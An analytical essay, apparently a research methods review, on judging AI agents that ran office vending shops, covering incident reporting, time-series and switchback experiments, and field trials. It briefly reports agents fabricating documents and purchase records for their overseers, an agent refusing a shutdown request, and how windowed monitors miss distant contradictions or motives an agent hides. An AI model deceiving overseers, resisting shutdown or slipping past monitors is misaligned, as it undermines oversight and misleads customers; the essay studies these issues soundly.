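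These cases are limited as evidence about customers because one of Andon Labs' founders was asking the questions in all three examples of deception the company printed, counting the imaginary Amazon script. Petersson's "Did you find the document yet?" also assumed that a document existed, and ordinary customers rarely ask for a safety inspection report. The company wrote that practically all the deception it had found consisted of making something up to please a customer. That may well be true, but the printed examples show how the agents answered their overseers.

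The refused offer for Irn-Bru is much weaker evidence. Claudius passed up at most $85, less the cost of delivery, and only if the customer's offer was serious. Anthropic used the incident to illustrate a habit of ignoring lucrative opportunities, but gave no other example.

The shop never signed the planned onion contract. If it had, each ten-cent rise in the price per pound would have cost $40. The agents missed a legal problem, but so would most people who run a snack shop, since few have heard of the 1958 law about onions. The shoplifting case is better evidence of poor judgement, because a human manager would be unlikely to respond to a report of theft by offering the witness a job at an illegal wage. Anthropic wrote only that an employee claimed to have seen the theft, so we don't know whether anyone stole anything.

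Retellings tend to drop details like these. The Decoder reported the shoplifting as fact. It also wrote that an employee had "completely dismantled the kiosk's power structure" and that Claudius had stripped control from Seymour Cash. In Anthropic's account, the staff were voting on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius made the serious mistake of treating this as an election for the job. Cash had no control to lose at that point, because the overseers gave it the job only afterward, as they had planned.

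### How the incidents came to light

Andon Labs relies on staff who read Slack, models that scan short stretches of output, and a later review of longer stretches. All three work best at catching behaviour that looks odd in the text.

Staff could keep up with the customers' conversations, but not with the tool calls, the reasoning or the messages between agents. A reader of the chat will also miss politely worded mistakes. For example, Claudius promised to keep the Irn-Bru request in mind, which is an ordinary reply from a shopkeeper and looks like a mistake only to someone who knows that the drink costs $15 online.

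The real-time monitors look for clear misalignment or obviously harmful content. Suppose each one reads a window of 50 messages and shares the last ten with the next. Two messages up to ten places apart will always share a window, but two messages 50 or more places apart never will. If a customer orders a hat in message 100 and the agent denies in message 400 that the order existed, no monitor sees both messages, so the denial looks like good customer service.

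The later review can catch that contradiction if both messages fall within one of its longer stretches. It can't catch anything missing from the log, such as somebody taking a can without paying. A reviewing model may also overlook what the agent overlooked, because language models often make the same mistakes. Andon Labs acknowledged that a more capable agent might keep its real motives out of its output if it realised that people monitor it.

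The company did not estimate how many incidents it misses. To do so, it could plant known faults in copies of old logs and count how many the monitors find. It could also adapt a method biologists use to estimate fish populations, in which they mark and release some fish, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

To estimate how many incidents a shop had, a person and a model would search the same logs separately. If the person finds 30 incidents, the model finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the model has found 40% of the person's incidents. If it has also found 40% of all incidents, the total is 50. Together they have found 38, so about 12 remain unfound. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If some incidents are hard for both to spot, as seems likely, the true total is higher.

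### From stories to rates

Andon Labs' safety report contains eight numbered examples. Five involve agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, two involve gpt-oss-20b and one involves GPT-5. These counts don't show that Claude misbehaved most, because the company didn't report how long each model had been in charge of a machine. OpenAI had released both of its models only that month, so they had been running for a few weeks at most. Three of the six models the company used don't appear in the examples.

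A rate needs a denominator, the number of times the behaviour could have occurred. Suppose the agents sent 20,000 replies, and ten of the 500 users each received one reply containing an invented fact. That is 2% of users but 0.05% of replies. The first figure would matter more to a company worried about complaints, and the second to an engineer comparing two models. Either figure would be far more informative than ten excerpts.

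A rate also needs a coding rule, a written definition of what counts. Andon Labs conceded that deception can be hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness. It also reported in August 2025 that no agent had refused to be shut down. Lichtenberg reported that the following June, Vendo refused a Fortune staff member's request to shut itself down. One coder might count this as good security, because a customer shouldn't be able to close the shop, while another might count it as resistance to shutdown. A rule that counts only refusals of people with authority over the agent would settle this case, but researchers would have to write it before anyone read the logs.

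Even with a rule, two coders will disagree, and the usual way of reporting their agreement can hide it. If they label 200 replies, they might both call ten of them fabrications, each call five more fabrications that the other does not, and agree that the remaining 180 are fine. They would then agree on 95% of all replies, but on only half of the 20 that at least one of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that adjusts for chance agreement, would be about 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

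Stories can still be useful without a rate if researchers collect them systematically. The American psychologist John Flanagan described a method for this, the critical incident technique, in 1954, after studying aircrew during the Second World War. The researcher first states the job's purpose. People who have watched the work then describe specific occasions when somebody did it notably well or badly, including what led up to each one and what resulted. The researcher sorts these descriptions into categories and keeps collecting until new ones stop adding categories. The resulting list of behaviours that matter in the job can guide training or a checklist.

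In an office shop, this would mean asking customers, restockers and overseers the same questions every week, about good work as well as bad. Anthropic's first report listed things Claudius had done well, such as finding sellers of Dutch chocolate milk. But neither company explained how it chose its examples, so we can't tell whether the reports cover nearly all the kinds of failure or only the most memorable ones.

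Incident databases collect reports from many organisations so that people can look for patterns across them. The AI Incident Database's entry for the newsroom trial shows how much these records depend on how incidents are coded. The entry classifies the harm as unintentional, although the reporters were trying to cause it. It gives the date as 18 December 2025, when the article appeared, but the trial began in mid-November, according to the republished article in To Vima. The database's page on Andon Labs lists no other incident, although the company's own report gives eight examples. A count from such a database therefore mostly reflects which incidents journalists noticed and somebody submitted.

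Better records would make the entries easier to compare. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that an incident report include the version of each tool the agent used and whether the tool required a login or billing details. It also recommends that developers keep a record of the agent's calls to each tool and what the tool returned. Such a record would show at once that no call had taken place in the case of the fabricated Amazon script.

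### Stories from companies with a stake

Anthropic sells the model that ran the shop, and Andon Labs needs people to take an interest in AI-run businesses. Some critics have called the project marketing. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) assumed that Anthropic knew how the newsroom trial would end, and found it a little less amusing for that reason. A more serious criticism is that failing to run a snack shop well is good publicity. Readers laugh at the shopkeeper but accept that the model must be good at other things, and a company that has admitted early failures is easier to believe when it later announces a success.

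Both companies did, however, publish failures that they could have kept quiet about. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius, and Andon Labs wrote that its agents were "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. The founders of Andon Labs also argue that AI-run businesses are coming anyway, and that they would rather run them first "while monitoring every interaction", as Observer quotes them. They also display poor results in the store itself. Screens inside Andon Market show its sales to the dollar, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes a reporter from SFGate. By September 2026 the agent's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000.

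Publishing failures is a good answer to the charge of hiding them, but the companies still chose which ones to print. These tend to be funny, self-contained and harmless. A machine that runs out of water every Thursday is less likely to be written up than a chat about eternal transcendence, though it might matter more to an office manager. The selection can also make an agent look worse than it is, because nobody writes up 1,000 uneventful sales, so we can't assume the stories flatter the agents overall.

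The companies' promotional claims are less careful than their reports. In a recruitment text on Y Combinator's site, Andon Labs calls its first vending machine "a huge hit". That can be true even though the shop made no profit, since a shop that gives things away is likely to be popular. Petersson makes a stronger claim when he doubts that humans could do much better, and Lichtenberg's article contains no figures to support it. To test it, a person would have to run the same shop with the same customers.

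Even figures exact to the dollar can be hard to interpret. Observer reports that Andon Market's rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If the rent came out of Luna's budget, it would account for all but $2,500 of the $40,000 fall. That $2,500 and the store's modest takings would then have had to cover stock, model fees and two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs the workers, so it probably pays at least some of these costs from another account, but a visitor couldn't tell that from the screens.

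The companies could address much of the suspicion with little effort. They could announce before a trial which figures they will publish, and then publish them every week, good or bad. Alongside the stories they choose to tell, they could print 50 conversations picked at random, with the names removed, so readers could see how much the famous exchanges differ from ordinary ones.

### A one-page reporting template

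The shop's weekly record would cover each machine separately.

| Item | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Setup | Model, instructions and tools, with versions and the date of every change |
| Activity | Days open, people who wrote, people who bought, replies sent, completed sales |
| Takings | Sales in dollars, with discounts, refunds and store credit on separate lines |
| Costs | Goods, delivery, payment fees, labour, model fees and equipment, and who paid each |
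| Balance | Cash, unsold stock at purchase price, and goods or credit owed to customers |
| Human help | Minutes spent on each task, purchases refused and their value, decisions corrected |
| Search for incidents | Share of the log that people read, share that models read, and how many incidents each found alone and both found |

A second form would accompany every incident, including those that never reach a public report.

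| Item | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Event | Time, model, messages before and after, tool calls and what the tools returned |
| Trigger | Ordinary customer, deliberate tester, staff member, another agent, or none |
| Category | Label from a list written in advance, with each coder's choice |
| Money | Amounts promised, ordered, paid, delivered and reversed |
| Discovery | Who or what noticed it, how long afterwards, and what they did |
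| Frequency | Incidents in the same category that month, and the number of occasions on which one could have occurred |
| Reason for publishing | Drawn by lot, largest loss, new kind of behaviour, or good story |

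## What can be inferred from successive phases of one shop

Claudius's shop lost money in phase one and was making a profit in most weeks by the end of phase two. Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to newer models and changed about ten other things during 2025, any of which might have caused the improvement.

### What changed between the phases

The table lists the changes that Anthropic described, with one way in which each could have affected profit.

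| Change | Possible effect on profit |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5, in place of 3.7 | Better judgement in every task |
| Rewritten instructions | Fewer unwise discounts |
| Customer database | Fewer forgotten orders and promises |
| Purchase costs always visible | Less stock sold at a loss |
| Web browser and deeper research | Better suppliers, more realistic delivery dates |
| Payment links | Fewer special orders that nobody paid for |
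| Reminders and feedback forms | Fewer missed tasks |
| Compulsory checks before quoting | Higher prices on special orders |
| Chief-executive agent | Fewer discounts, more refunds |
| Merchandise agent | More sales of goods that staff could not get free |
| Laser etching machine | Cheaper engraving |
| New machines in San Francisco, New York and London | More customers, and fresh ones |
| Customers tired of bargaining | Fewer concessions, whoever ran the shop |

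Between phases, Anthropic did not train a model specifically for shopkeeping or add new defences against customers who tried to manipulate the agent, so neither can explain the improvement.

A confounder is a second possible cause that changes along with the one under study. Some types of tungsten cube became profitable in phase two, but by then at least five possible causes had changed. The shop had a newer model, visible purchase costs, compulsory price research, an agent that specialised in merchandise, and its own etching machine. Any of these could have turned a loss on a cube into a profit.

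The boundary between the phases is also unclear, because Anthropic "continued to iterate on the architecture throughout". An article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), dates phase one from 13 March to 17 April, about five weeks. Anthropic reported in June that Andon Labs had given Claudius more advanced tools since then. A weekly chart therefore has about five points for the original setup, followed by months in which the setup kept changing.

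Some recovery was likely even if nobody had changed anything. Phase one included the disastrous order of metal cubes, and a shop usually does better for a while after a rare blunder, an effect called regression to the mean. This does not explain the long run of profitable weeks from October well, though, because Claudius gave out discounts and free goods throughout phase one.

The newer models could well have been the main cause of the office shop's improvement. In a later version of Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average and Gemini 3 Pro into just under $5,500, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* (2026). But a large effect in a simulation does not show how much of the improvement in the real shop came from the model.

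### Did the procedures help more than the chief executive?

Anthropic counted the compulsory checks "among the most impactful changes" and wrote that the chief executive "wasn't much help" and might have done harm.

The judgement about procedures is fairly convincing because it doesn't depend on the profit chart. Anyone with the logs could compare the quotes from before and after the new rule to see whether the agent did the research and whether the price covered the cost. Social scientists call this process tracing, and it requires less guessing because each step between the change and the result is visible.

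It is harder to say how much profit the checks added. They also raised prices and lengthened waits, which drives some customers away. The checks relied on the improved research tools, which Anthropic said "helped a lot as well", and on a model that would stick to a procedure. Sonnet 3.7 had planned to abolish discount codes but dropped the plan within days, so it might have skipped a checklist too. If the effect of the checks depended on the tools or the model, which statisticians call an interaction, there is no single figure for what the checks contributed.

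Anthropic also predicted part of the result. In June it named stronger prompts, better search tools and a customer database as likely remedies. That prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation made afterwards, although the same people chose the remedies, applied them and judged whether they had worked.

The evidence that the chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped or hurt the shop is weaker. Discounts fell after it arrived, but this is another before-and-after comparison, and better prompts and tired customers could also explain the fall. Cash's decisions are good evidence that it was a poor checker, but weak evidence of what the shop would have earned without it, since its sales targets might have pushed Claudius to sell more. The published figures are consistent with a modest net gain from Cash.

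### The interrupted time series

Epidemiologists often face a similar problem when a law takes effect everywhere at once and leaves no comparison group. They commonly use an interrupted time series, measuring an outcome many times before and after the change and estimating how far it departed from its earlier trend. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) explains the method using Italy's ban on smoking in public places. In 59 months of hospital records, admissions for acute coronary events fell by an estimated 11% after the ban.

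For an office shop, a simple version of the model would be:

Yₜ = a + bt + cXₜ + eₜ

Here Yₜ is the shop's profit in week t. The level, a, is the line's value at week zero. The trend, b, is how much profit was already rising or falling each week. Xₜ is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, so c is the size of the jump in profit that came with the change. The error, eₜ, is everything else that affected profit that week, such as a public holiday or a miscounted shelf. Extending the line a + bt past the change gives the counterfactual, an estimate of what the shop would have earned without the change.

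Suppose a shop runs for 12 weeks and gets a new model at the start of week 7. These profits, in dollars, are invented.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | −87 | −102 | −81 | −70 | −90 | −65 | 9 | 30 | 11 | 40 | 38 | 37 |

Average profit rose by $110, from −$82.50 to $27.50. But profit was already climbing, and the best-fitting line has a trend of $5 a week and a jump of $80. The trend accounts for the other $30, because the midpoints of the two halves are six weeks apart. The usual 95% confidence interval for the jump runs from about $52 to $108, which is wide for such a tidy series.

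Suppose that a chief-executive agent also arrived at the start of week 7. The equation then needs two terms for the changes, mMₜ for the model and kKₜ for the chief executive. Since Mₜ and Kₜ are both 0 through week 6 and both 1 afterwards, the two terms add up to (m + k)Xₜ. The data can show that m + k is about $80, but not how much of that comes from each change.

| Explanation | Effect of model | Effect of manager | Combined jump |
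|---|---|---|---|
| The manager did nothing | $80 | $0 | $80 |
| The manager did harm | $110 | −$30 | $80 |
| The manager did most of the work | $20 | $60 | $80 |

All three explanations predict the same profit in every week. The second row is Anthropic's suspicion that the shop made money in spite of its chief executive, Cash, but someone who admired Cash could defend the third equally well. Another year of data would give a more precise estimate of the total, but it would not show how much each cause contributed.

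The confidence interval also assumes that each week's error is unrelated to the last, which is unlikely in a shop because a craze for cubes or a pile of unsold hats lasts several weeks. Such correlation between nearby measurements is called autocorrelation. If it is 0.5 for adjacent weeks and halves with each further week between them, the average of 12 weeks is about as precise as the average of four or five unrelated ones. An analyst who ignores autocorrelation will report an interval that is too narrow.

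Correcting for autocorrelation requires a long series of measurements. *Power of a randomization test*, a methodological paper on single-case studies, notes that such studies usually have far too few measurements to identify the pattern of autocorrelation. Five weeks of phase one would certainly provide too few.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise researchers to decide what kind of change they expect before they look at the data. A new model should have an effect from its first quote, so a sudden jump is a reasonable guess. A customer database starts empty and becomes more useful as it fills, so its effect should build gradually. If Anthropic had written down such expectations for each change, the shape of the profit chart might have provided weak evidence about which change was responsible. Choosing the shape after seeing the data is much less useful, because some shape will nearly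 always fit.

### Staggering and withdrawing changes

The easiest improvement would have been to make one change at a time. If the manager in the invented shop had arrived in week 10 instead of week 7, the experimenters could have seen what the new model did without a manager in weeks 7 to 9. Three weeks is not much, and anything else that happened in week 10 would still confound the manager's effect, but they could have begun to separate that effect from the model's.

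A change can also reach different parts of one shop at different times. Tanious and Onghena (2019), in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*, call this a multiple baseline design. In their example, a therapist treats a patient's fear of crowds for a while before moving on to the fear of narrow spaces, and then to the fear of windowless rooms. If each fear subsides only when its own treatment begins, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

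Compulsory price checks would suit this design well. The experimenters could impose them on drinks in week 4, on snacks in week 7 and on special orders in week 10. If the margin on each group rose only when its checks began, the experimenters could rule out causes that affect the whole shop at once, such as a new model or tired customers. The main risk is that once the agent had to check drink prices, it would start checking the prices of everything else too, which would help the shop but spoil the comparison.

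The experimenters could also remove a change and then restore it. For example, they could run the shop without a manager (A), then with one (B), and then repeat both phases in the same order. This would let them check whether profit changes as predicted at three points: when the manager arrives, leaves and returns. Tanious and Onghena report that guidelines for such studies set a minimum of three demonstrations of the predicted change and three measurements per phase, preferably five. If profit is measured weekly, five measurements in each of the four phases would take 20 weeks.

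Choosing the switch dates at random strengthens the design, because nobody can then time the manager's arrival for a good week. If every phase must last at least three weeks, a 12-week trial allows only one schedule, while a 16-week trial allows 35.

Some changes are hard to reverse. Tanious and Onghena give the example of a pacemaker, which doctors can't remove just to see whether the dizziness comes back. In the shop, Anthropic could have switched off the chief executive for three weeks without hurting anyone, and could have gone back to Sonnet 3.7 for as long as it kept that model running. But it could not have restored its employees' earlier enthusiasm for haggling.

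### Switching at random

A switchback experiment switches the whole shop back and forth between setups on a random schedule. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, give the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing algorithm. If the company tried it on half the drivers in a city, their behaviour would affect the other half and make the comparison misleading, so the company switches the whole city. An office shop has the same problem because customers share a Slack channel and can copy each other's discounts.

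Suppose the experimenters want to know whether Cash raised profit. They pick six of the next 12 weeks at random, from 924 possible choices, and run Cash only in those weeks. At the end they subtract average weekly profit without Cash from average weekly profit with it.

They can use a randomisation test to judge whether the difference could be luck. If Cash made no difference in any week, the shop would have earned the same 12 profits whichever weeks they had drawn, so they can relabel the weeks in all 924 ways and calculate the difference each time. The p-value is the share of these differences at least as large as the real one. If the six weeks with Cash were the six most profitable, only the actual schedule gives a difference that large, and p is 1/924, or about 0.001. If they had decided to count a large difference in either direction, the lowest possible p-value would be 2/924.

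Because the experimenters drew the schedule at random, the test does not require the errors to follow a bell curve or the weeks to be independent. But it needs enough possible schedules. If they switch less often and divide the 12 weeks into four three-week blocks, two with Cash and two without, only six schedules are possible. In this invented example, Cash worked in blocks 1 and 3, and the blocks earned $120, $40, $100 and $60.

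| Blocks labelled "with Cash" | Average with | Average without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (actual schedule) | $110 | $50 | $60 |
| 1 and 4 | $90 | $70 | $20 |
| 1 and 2 | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| 3 and 4 | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| 2 and 3 | $70 | $90 | −$20 |
| 2 and 4 | $50 | $110 | −$60 |

The shop more than doubled its profit with Cash, and Cash's two blocks were the best two. This is the strongest result the design can produce, but its p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, because there are only six ways to assign two of the four blocks to Cash. Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 0.05. Six blocks would allow 20 schedules and a p-value of exactly 0.05 at best, while eight would allow 70 schedules and a p-value of about 0.014 at best. Recording profit daily instead of weekly would not help, since the number of possible schedules would stay the same.

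With 12 separate weeks, a random draw could put Cash in charge for the first six and leave it out for the last six, which is just a before-and-after comparison. The experimenters can avoid this by pairing neighbouring weeks and tossing a coin to decide which week of each pair Cash runs. Pairing spreads any trend almost evenly between the two setups, and the 64 possible schedules still allow a p-value as low as about 0.016.

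On these figures, switching as often as possible looks best. The argument for longer blocks is that a shop doesn't start afresh when its management changes.

### What one week leaves to the next

Carry-over is an effect that outlasts the setup that caused it. Tanious and Onghena reproduce the case of a 35-year-old woman with a brain injury whose therapists switched between standard occupational therapy and a new approach. Her average score on daily tasks was about 30% under the standard therapy, 64% under the new one, 54% when the standard therapy returned and 86% when the new one did. She seems to have kept much of what she had learned. A therapist who compared only the middle two periods would have thought the new approach much less effective than it was.

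One setup can affect the next in several ways. A customer who got a discount last week expects one this week. The shop may sell a cube at a loss under one setup and deliver it three weeks later under another, whose accounts then bear the cost. Store credit issued under one setup can likewise be spent under the next. The agent's notes and customer database also carry over, including their errors. Vendo's notes, for example, listed purchases it had never made, and a new setup that inherited notes like these would expect deliveries that nobody had ordered.

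Carry-over often makes two setups look more alike than they are, but it can also make one look better than it is. If a lenient setup draws a crowd by giving away crisps for a week, a strict setup that takes over on Monday will sell to that crowd at full price without bearing the cost of the giveaway. A company that then adopted the strict setup permanently would earn less than that phase suggested.

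Several remedies help:

- Leave out the first week or two after each switch, as drug trials do when they wait for one medicine to wash out before measuring the next.
- Charge every cost to the week in which the agent made the promise, even if the bill arrives later.
- Keep a separate copy of the notes for each setup, and give both an accurate list of stock, cash and outstanding orders.
- Keep the schedule secret, so that customers cannot save their requests for a lenient week.

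Each of these has a drawback. Leaving out one week in every two discards half the data. An agent with separate notes returns from a break knowing nothing about the conversations it missed, so it runs the shop worse than it would without breaks. Experimenters also cannot reset customers' memories.

Bojinov and colleagues worked out how to schedule the switches when carry-over lasts a known time. For 12 periods and carry-over that lasts two periods, they recommend tossing a fair coin at the start of periods 1, 5, 7 and 9 and keeping the chosen setup until the next toss. Their estimate uses a period only if the same setup was also in place for the two periods before it. If every toss after the first changes the setup, the estimate uses only periods 3, 4, 11 and 12.

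If a shop switched by the week, this design's four coin tosses would allow only 16 schedules, so the lowest possible p-value would be 1/16, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. There would also be a one in eight chance that all four tosses agreed, in which case the shop would never switch and there would be nothing to compare. Fourteen weeks would allow five tosses and a p-value as low as 1/32.

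When experimenters don't know how long carry-over lasts, it is safer to overestimate it than to underestimate it. In one of Bojinov and colleagues' simulations, the true effect was 3 and carry-over lasted two periods. Assuming one period gave an average estimate of about 2. Assuming three gave the right estimate on average, but with about 50% more variance. The randomisation test can still show whether the setups differ at all after a wrong guess, but the estimated size of the difference is wrong if the guess was too low.

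The experimenters could in principle measure how long carry-over lasts instead of guessing. For each comparison of two possible lengths, Bojinov and colleagues suggest a trial over 100 times as long as the carry-over itself. If the effects of a discount linger for two weeks, one comparison would take nearly four years in one office, and most models would be obsolete long before it finished.

A switchback trial in a single shop therefore makes sense for changes with quick and short-lived effects, such as a price check or a limit on store credit. It is a poor way to study a customer database, because the database is meant to carry information from one week to the next. Randomising across many shops would avoid some of these problems, but few experimenters have enough shops to do this.

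### Replaying old requests

Many of the experimenters' questions are about the agent's decisions, which they can test by replaying saved requests, as in the proposed test of the manager. If they also restore the notes and stock records from the time of each request, a difference between two setups can't be due to tired customers or new offices.

Replay is especially good at separating the effects of changes made at the same time. It can test the old model with the new checklist and the new model without it, even if neither combination ever ran the shop. These invented results give the share of 400 special orders that each combination priced below cost.

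| | No compulsory checks | Compulsory checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 12% |
| New model | 10% | 4% |

In the real shop, the share of bad quotes would have fallen from 30% to 4%, but its owners couldn't tell how much of the drop came from the new model and how much from the checks. The replay would mostly answer that. Either change alone removes most of the bad quotes, and the checks lower the rate by 18 percentage points with the old model but only 6 with the new one. That difference would matter to a company planning to use a cheaper, weaker model.

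Researchers can also send the same request to the same setup 20 times. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the shop's actual answer was one of many it might have given. Repeating the request shows whether a bad quote was typical or a fluke, which researchers can't tell from the original log.

Replaying a log with a new setup doesn't show how customers would have responded to different messages. Suppose Claudius quoted $40 for a cube in April and the customer bought it. If the new setup quotes $70, the log contains no reply to that price. The customer might have paid, haggled or walked away. Bojinov and colleagues describe the fundamental difficulty of switchback trials as "we only observe one assignment path", and the same difficulty applies to logs. Researchers can use replay to count bad quotes, but they can't estimate the effect on profits without assuming how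 customers would have behaved.

Long conversations are the hardest to replay against a new setup. Katherine Long of The Wall Street Journal needed more than 140 messages to win over the newsroom's agent, and she presumably chose many of them in response to its earlier replies. If a new setup answered her third message differently, the rest of her messages would no longer make sense. Its refusal of her final demand would be weak evidence that it could resist her, since she might have found another argument by then.

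The log is also a biased sample of requests. Customers ask for more when they know a shopkeeper gives in easily, so a log from phase one contains many demands that a strict agent would have discouraged. The log may also be out of date. An agent that searches the web during a replay finds today's prices, so the experimenters need to save the original search results, and these don't help if the new setup searches for something else. Finally, newer models' training data may include accounts of Project Vend, so an agent that declines a contract for onions may be recalling the story rather than applying an understanding of the law.

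A live version avoids the stale prices. According to Lichtenberg, Petersson recommends that large companies build a "shadow copy" of themselves and let an AI run it alongside the real business, to find out where it fails. In an office shop, a second setup would read each request as it arrived and draft its own answer, which nobody would send. Both setups would use the same day's prices. But the test wouldn't show whether anyone would have paid the second setup's prices, because customers would never receive its answers.

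## What field experiments in economics and management offer

When one shop is not enough to answer a question, an economist would usually add more shops and randomly choose which ones get the agent. Researchers have run such trials in factories, small firms, call centres and online stores, and several recent ones have tested AI systems. A trial of office shops can use most of the same methods.

### Who the subject is

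Harrison and List (2004), in *Field Experiments*, gave economists their usual way of classifying such studies. They named six factors that affect how close an experiment is to ordinary life: the people who take part, the information they bring, the goods, the trading rules, the stakes and the surroundings. The guide *Types of experiments* explains the four resulting types. The shop examples in the table are invented.

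| Type | Who takes part, and in what | A version with a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Usually students, in an abstract task | Students bargain with the agent over tokens |
| Artefactual field | The people of interest, in an abstract task | Office workers bargain over tokens |
| Framed field | The people of interest, with realistic goods, stakes or surroundings, who know about the experiment | Office workers buy snacks from a shop they know to be a test |
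| Natural field | The same, except that nobody knows about the experiment | Office workers buy snacks from what they take for an ordinary service |

Who takes part in an experiment can reverse its result. In a framed experiment at a sports-card show, List gave traders a mug or a bar of chocolate and let them swap it. Inexperienced traders tended to keep whatever they had, as prospect theory predicts. Traders with long market experience behaved as standard economics predicts. Engineers who build language models are similarly experienced at dealing with one, so their haggling may be a poor guide to how other people would haggle.

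What kind of field experiment Project Vend was depends on who counts as the subject. If the customers are the subjects, it resembles a framed field experiment, since they bought real goods at their own workplace and knew about the test. If the agent is the subject, it is closer to a natural field experiment, because the agent's instructions described a business and not a study. If the firm is the subject, and the question is whether having an agent run a shop raises profit, Project Vend had only one subject and no comparison.

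Anthropic drew conclusions about the agent, its customers, and firms. The blue blazer is evidence about the agent, and the staff's eventual boredom is evidence about the customers. The forecast of AI middle managers is about firms, for which a single shop provides the weakest evidence.

Natural field experiments currently have the most prestige, but List (2026) argues in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* that this doesn't count against lab experiments. Natural field experiments don't require anyone to hide the AI. In the job interview trial described below, the agent said at the start that it was an AI, and the researchers still classed the trial as a natural field experiment.

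### Advice for factories and small firms

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants in India and compared them with plants that did not get it. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years, the advice also led the firms to open more plants.

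The trial had only 17 firms, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. The researchers partly made up for this by measuring the same plants repeatedly between 2008 and 2011, which is encouraging for anyone who will never have hundreds of shops. But with so few firms the estimate is still rough, and in a 2011 working paper Bloom and colleagues had put the gain at 11%. Both figures support the claim that the advice helped, but I would not rely on either to the nearest per cent.

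In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a five-month experiment with 640 small-business entrepreneurs in Kenya, randomly giving some of them access to an AI adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The published version found no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But entrepreneurs who had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

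The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which advice they acted on. An agent's results in an office may likewise depend on the people around it, such as whether a restocker questions an odd order or fills it. If a trial reported only the average profit across its shops, readers could miss that the agent helped in well-run offices and did harm in badly run ones.

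### Agents that do the job themselves

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested an AI voice agent that replaced a person at one stage of recruitment, the job interview. A recruitment company was hiring customer service staff in the Philippines, and the experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of the 67,056 eligible applications to the AI agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

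Applicants randomly assigned to the AI received an offer 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% for those assigned to a human, a relative increase of 12%. They were also 17% more likely to start a job and stay for at least a month. When the company's recruiters were asked to predict the effect on offers, 36% forecast a fall and only 15% a rise. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive.

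These comparisons include everyone randomly assigned to the AI, even the 5% of applicants who ended the interview because they would not talk to an AI and the further 7% affected by technical problems. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis. Dropping those applicants would have hidden some of the agent's failures. A trial of shops should likewise keep a shop in the results even if it goes bankrupt or the office manager shuts it down before the trial ends.

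In the trial, a recruiter who conducted an interview also judged it, whereas a recruiter who judged an AI interview had taken no part in it. Some of the rise in offers could therefore come from separating the two tasks rather than from the AI's interviewing. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, also warns that the result comes from one provider, one labour market and one family of jobs.

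Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied customer service chats, which are closer to a shopkeeper's daily conversations. In August 2024 the Chinese retailer Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. An AI agent answered standardised enquiries for 302 of them, who supervised it and dealt with everything else. The other 345 handled all their own chats.

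Customers' ratings barely moved on average across all chats, but they fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale in the chats simple enough for the AI and rose by 0.091 in the others. The workers had more attention for the difficult chats once the AI had taken some of the easy ones. The rise is a spillover, an effect on something the treatment did not touch directly. An analyst who had no second group and compared the supervised workers' AI chats with their other chats would have added the rise to the fall and overstated the AI's damage by roughly a fifth.

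Alibaba also logged every human takeover. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published such a log for a shop. The AI finished 35% of its 11,069 chats without help. Workers took over 44% after software detected a problem beyond the AI's abilities, 9% after it detected a frustrated customer, and 12% on their own initiative. Ratings after takeovers for frustration were 0.928 points lower than for similar chats that people handled throughout, but there was no detectable difference after takeovers for problems beyond the AI's abilities.

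Wang and colleagues suggest that people should step in before the customer gets angry, but their experiment randomised which workers had the AI, not which chats a person took over. The software picked out customers who were already unhappy, while the matched human chats were not selected on that basis. To find out whether early help works, a trial would have to randomise the rule for stepping in.

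### The comparison shop

To interpret a claim that an agent raised profit, we need to know what the agent replaced. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report seven randomised trials at one large online retailer, with effects on sales ranging from none detectable to a 16.3% gain. The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought, compared with a control group that had no live help. Improved search raised sales by only 2 or 3% over a search system that already worked.

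| Comparison shop | What the difference in profit would show |
|---|---|
| Human shopkeeper | Whether the agent does the job better than a person |
| Fixed rules | Whether the agent's judgement adds anything to ordinary software |
| Same agent with an older model | How much the newer model contributes |
| The office's existing vending contractor | Whether the company would do better to change nothing |

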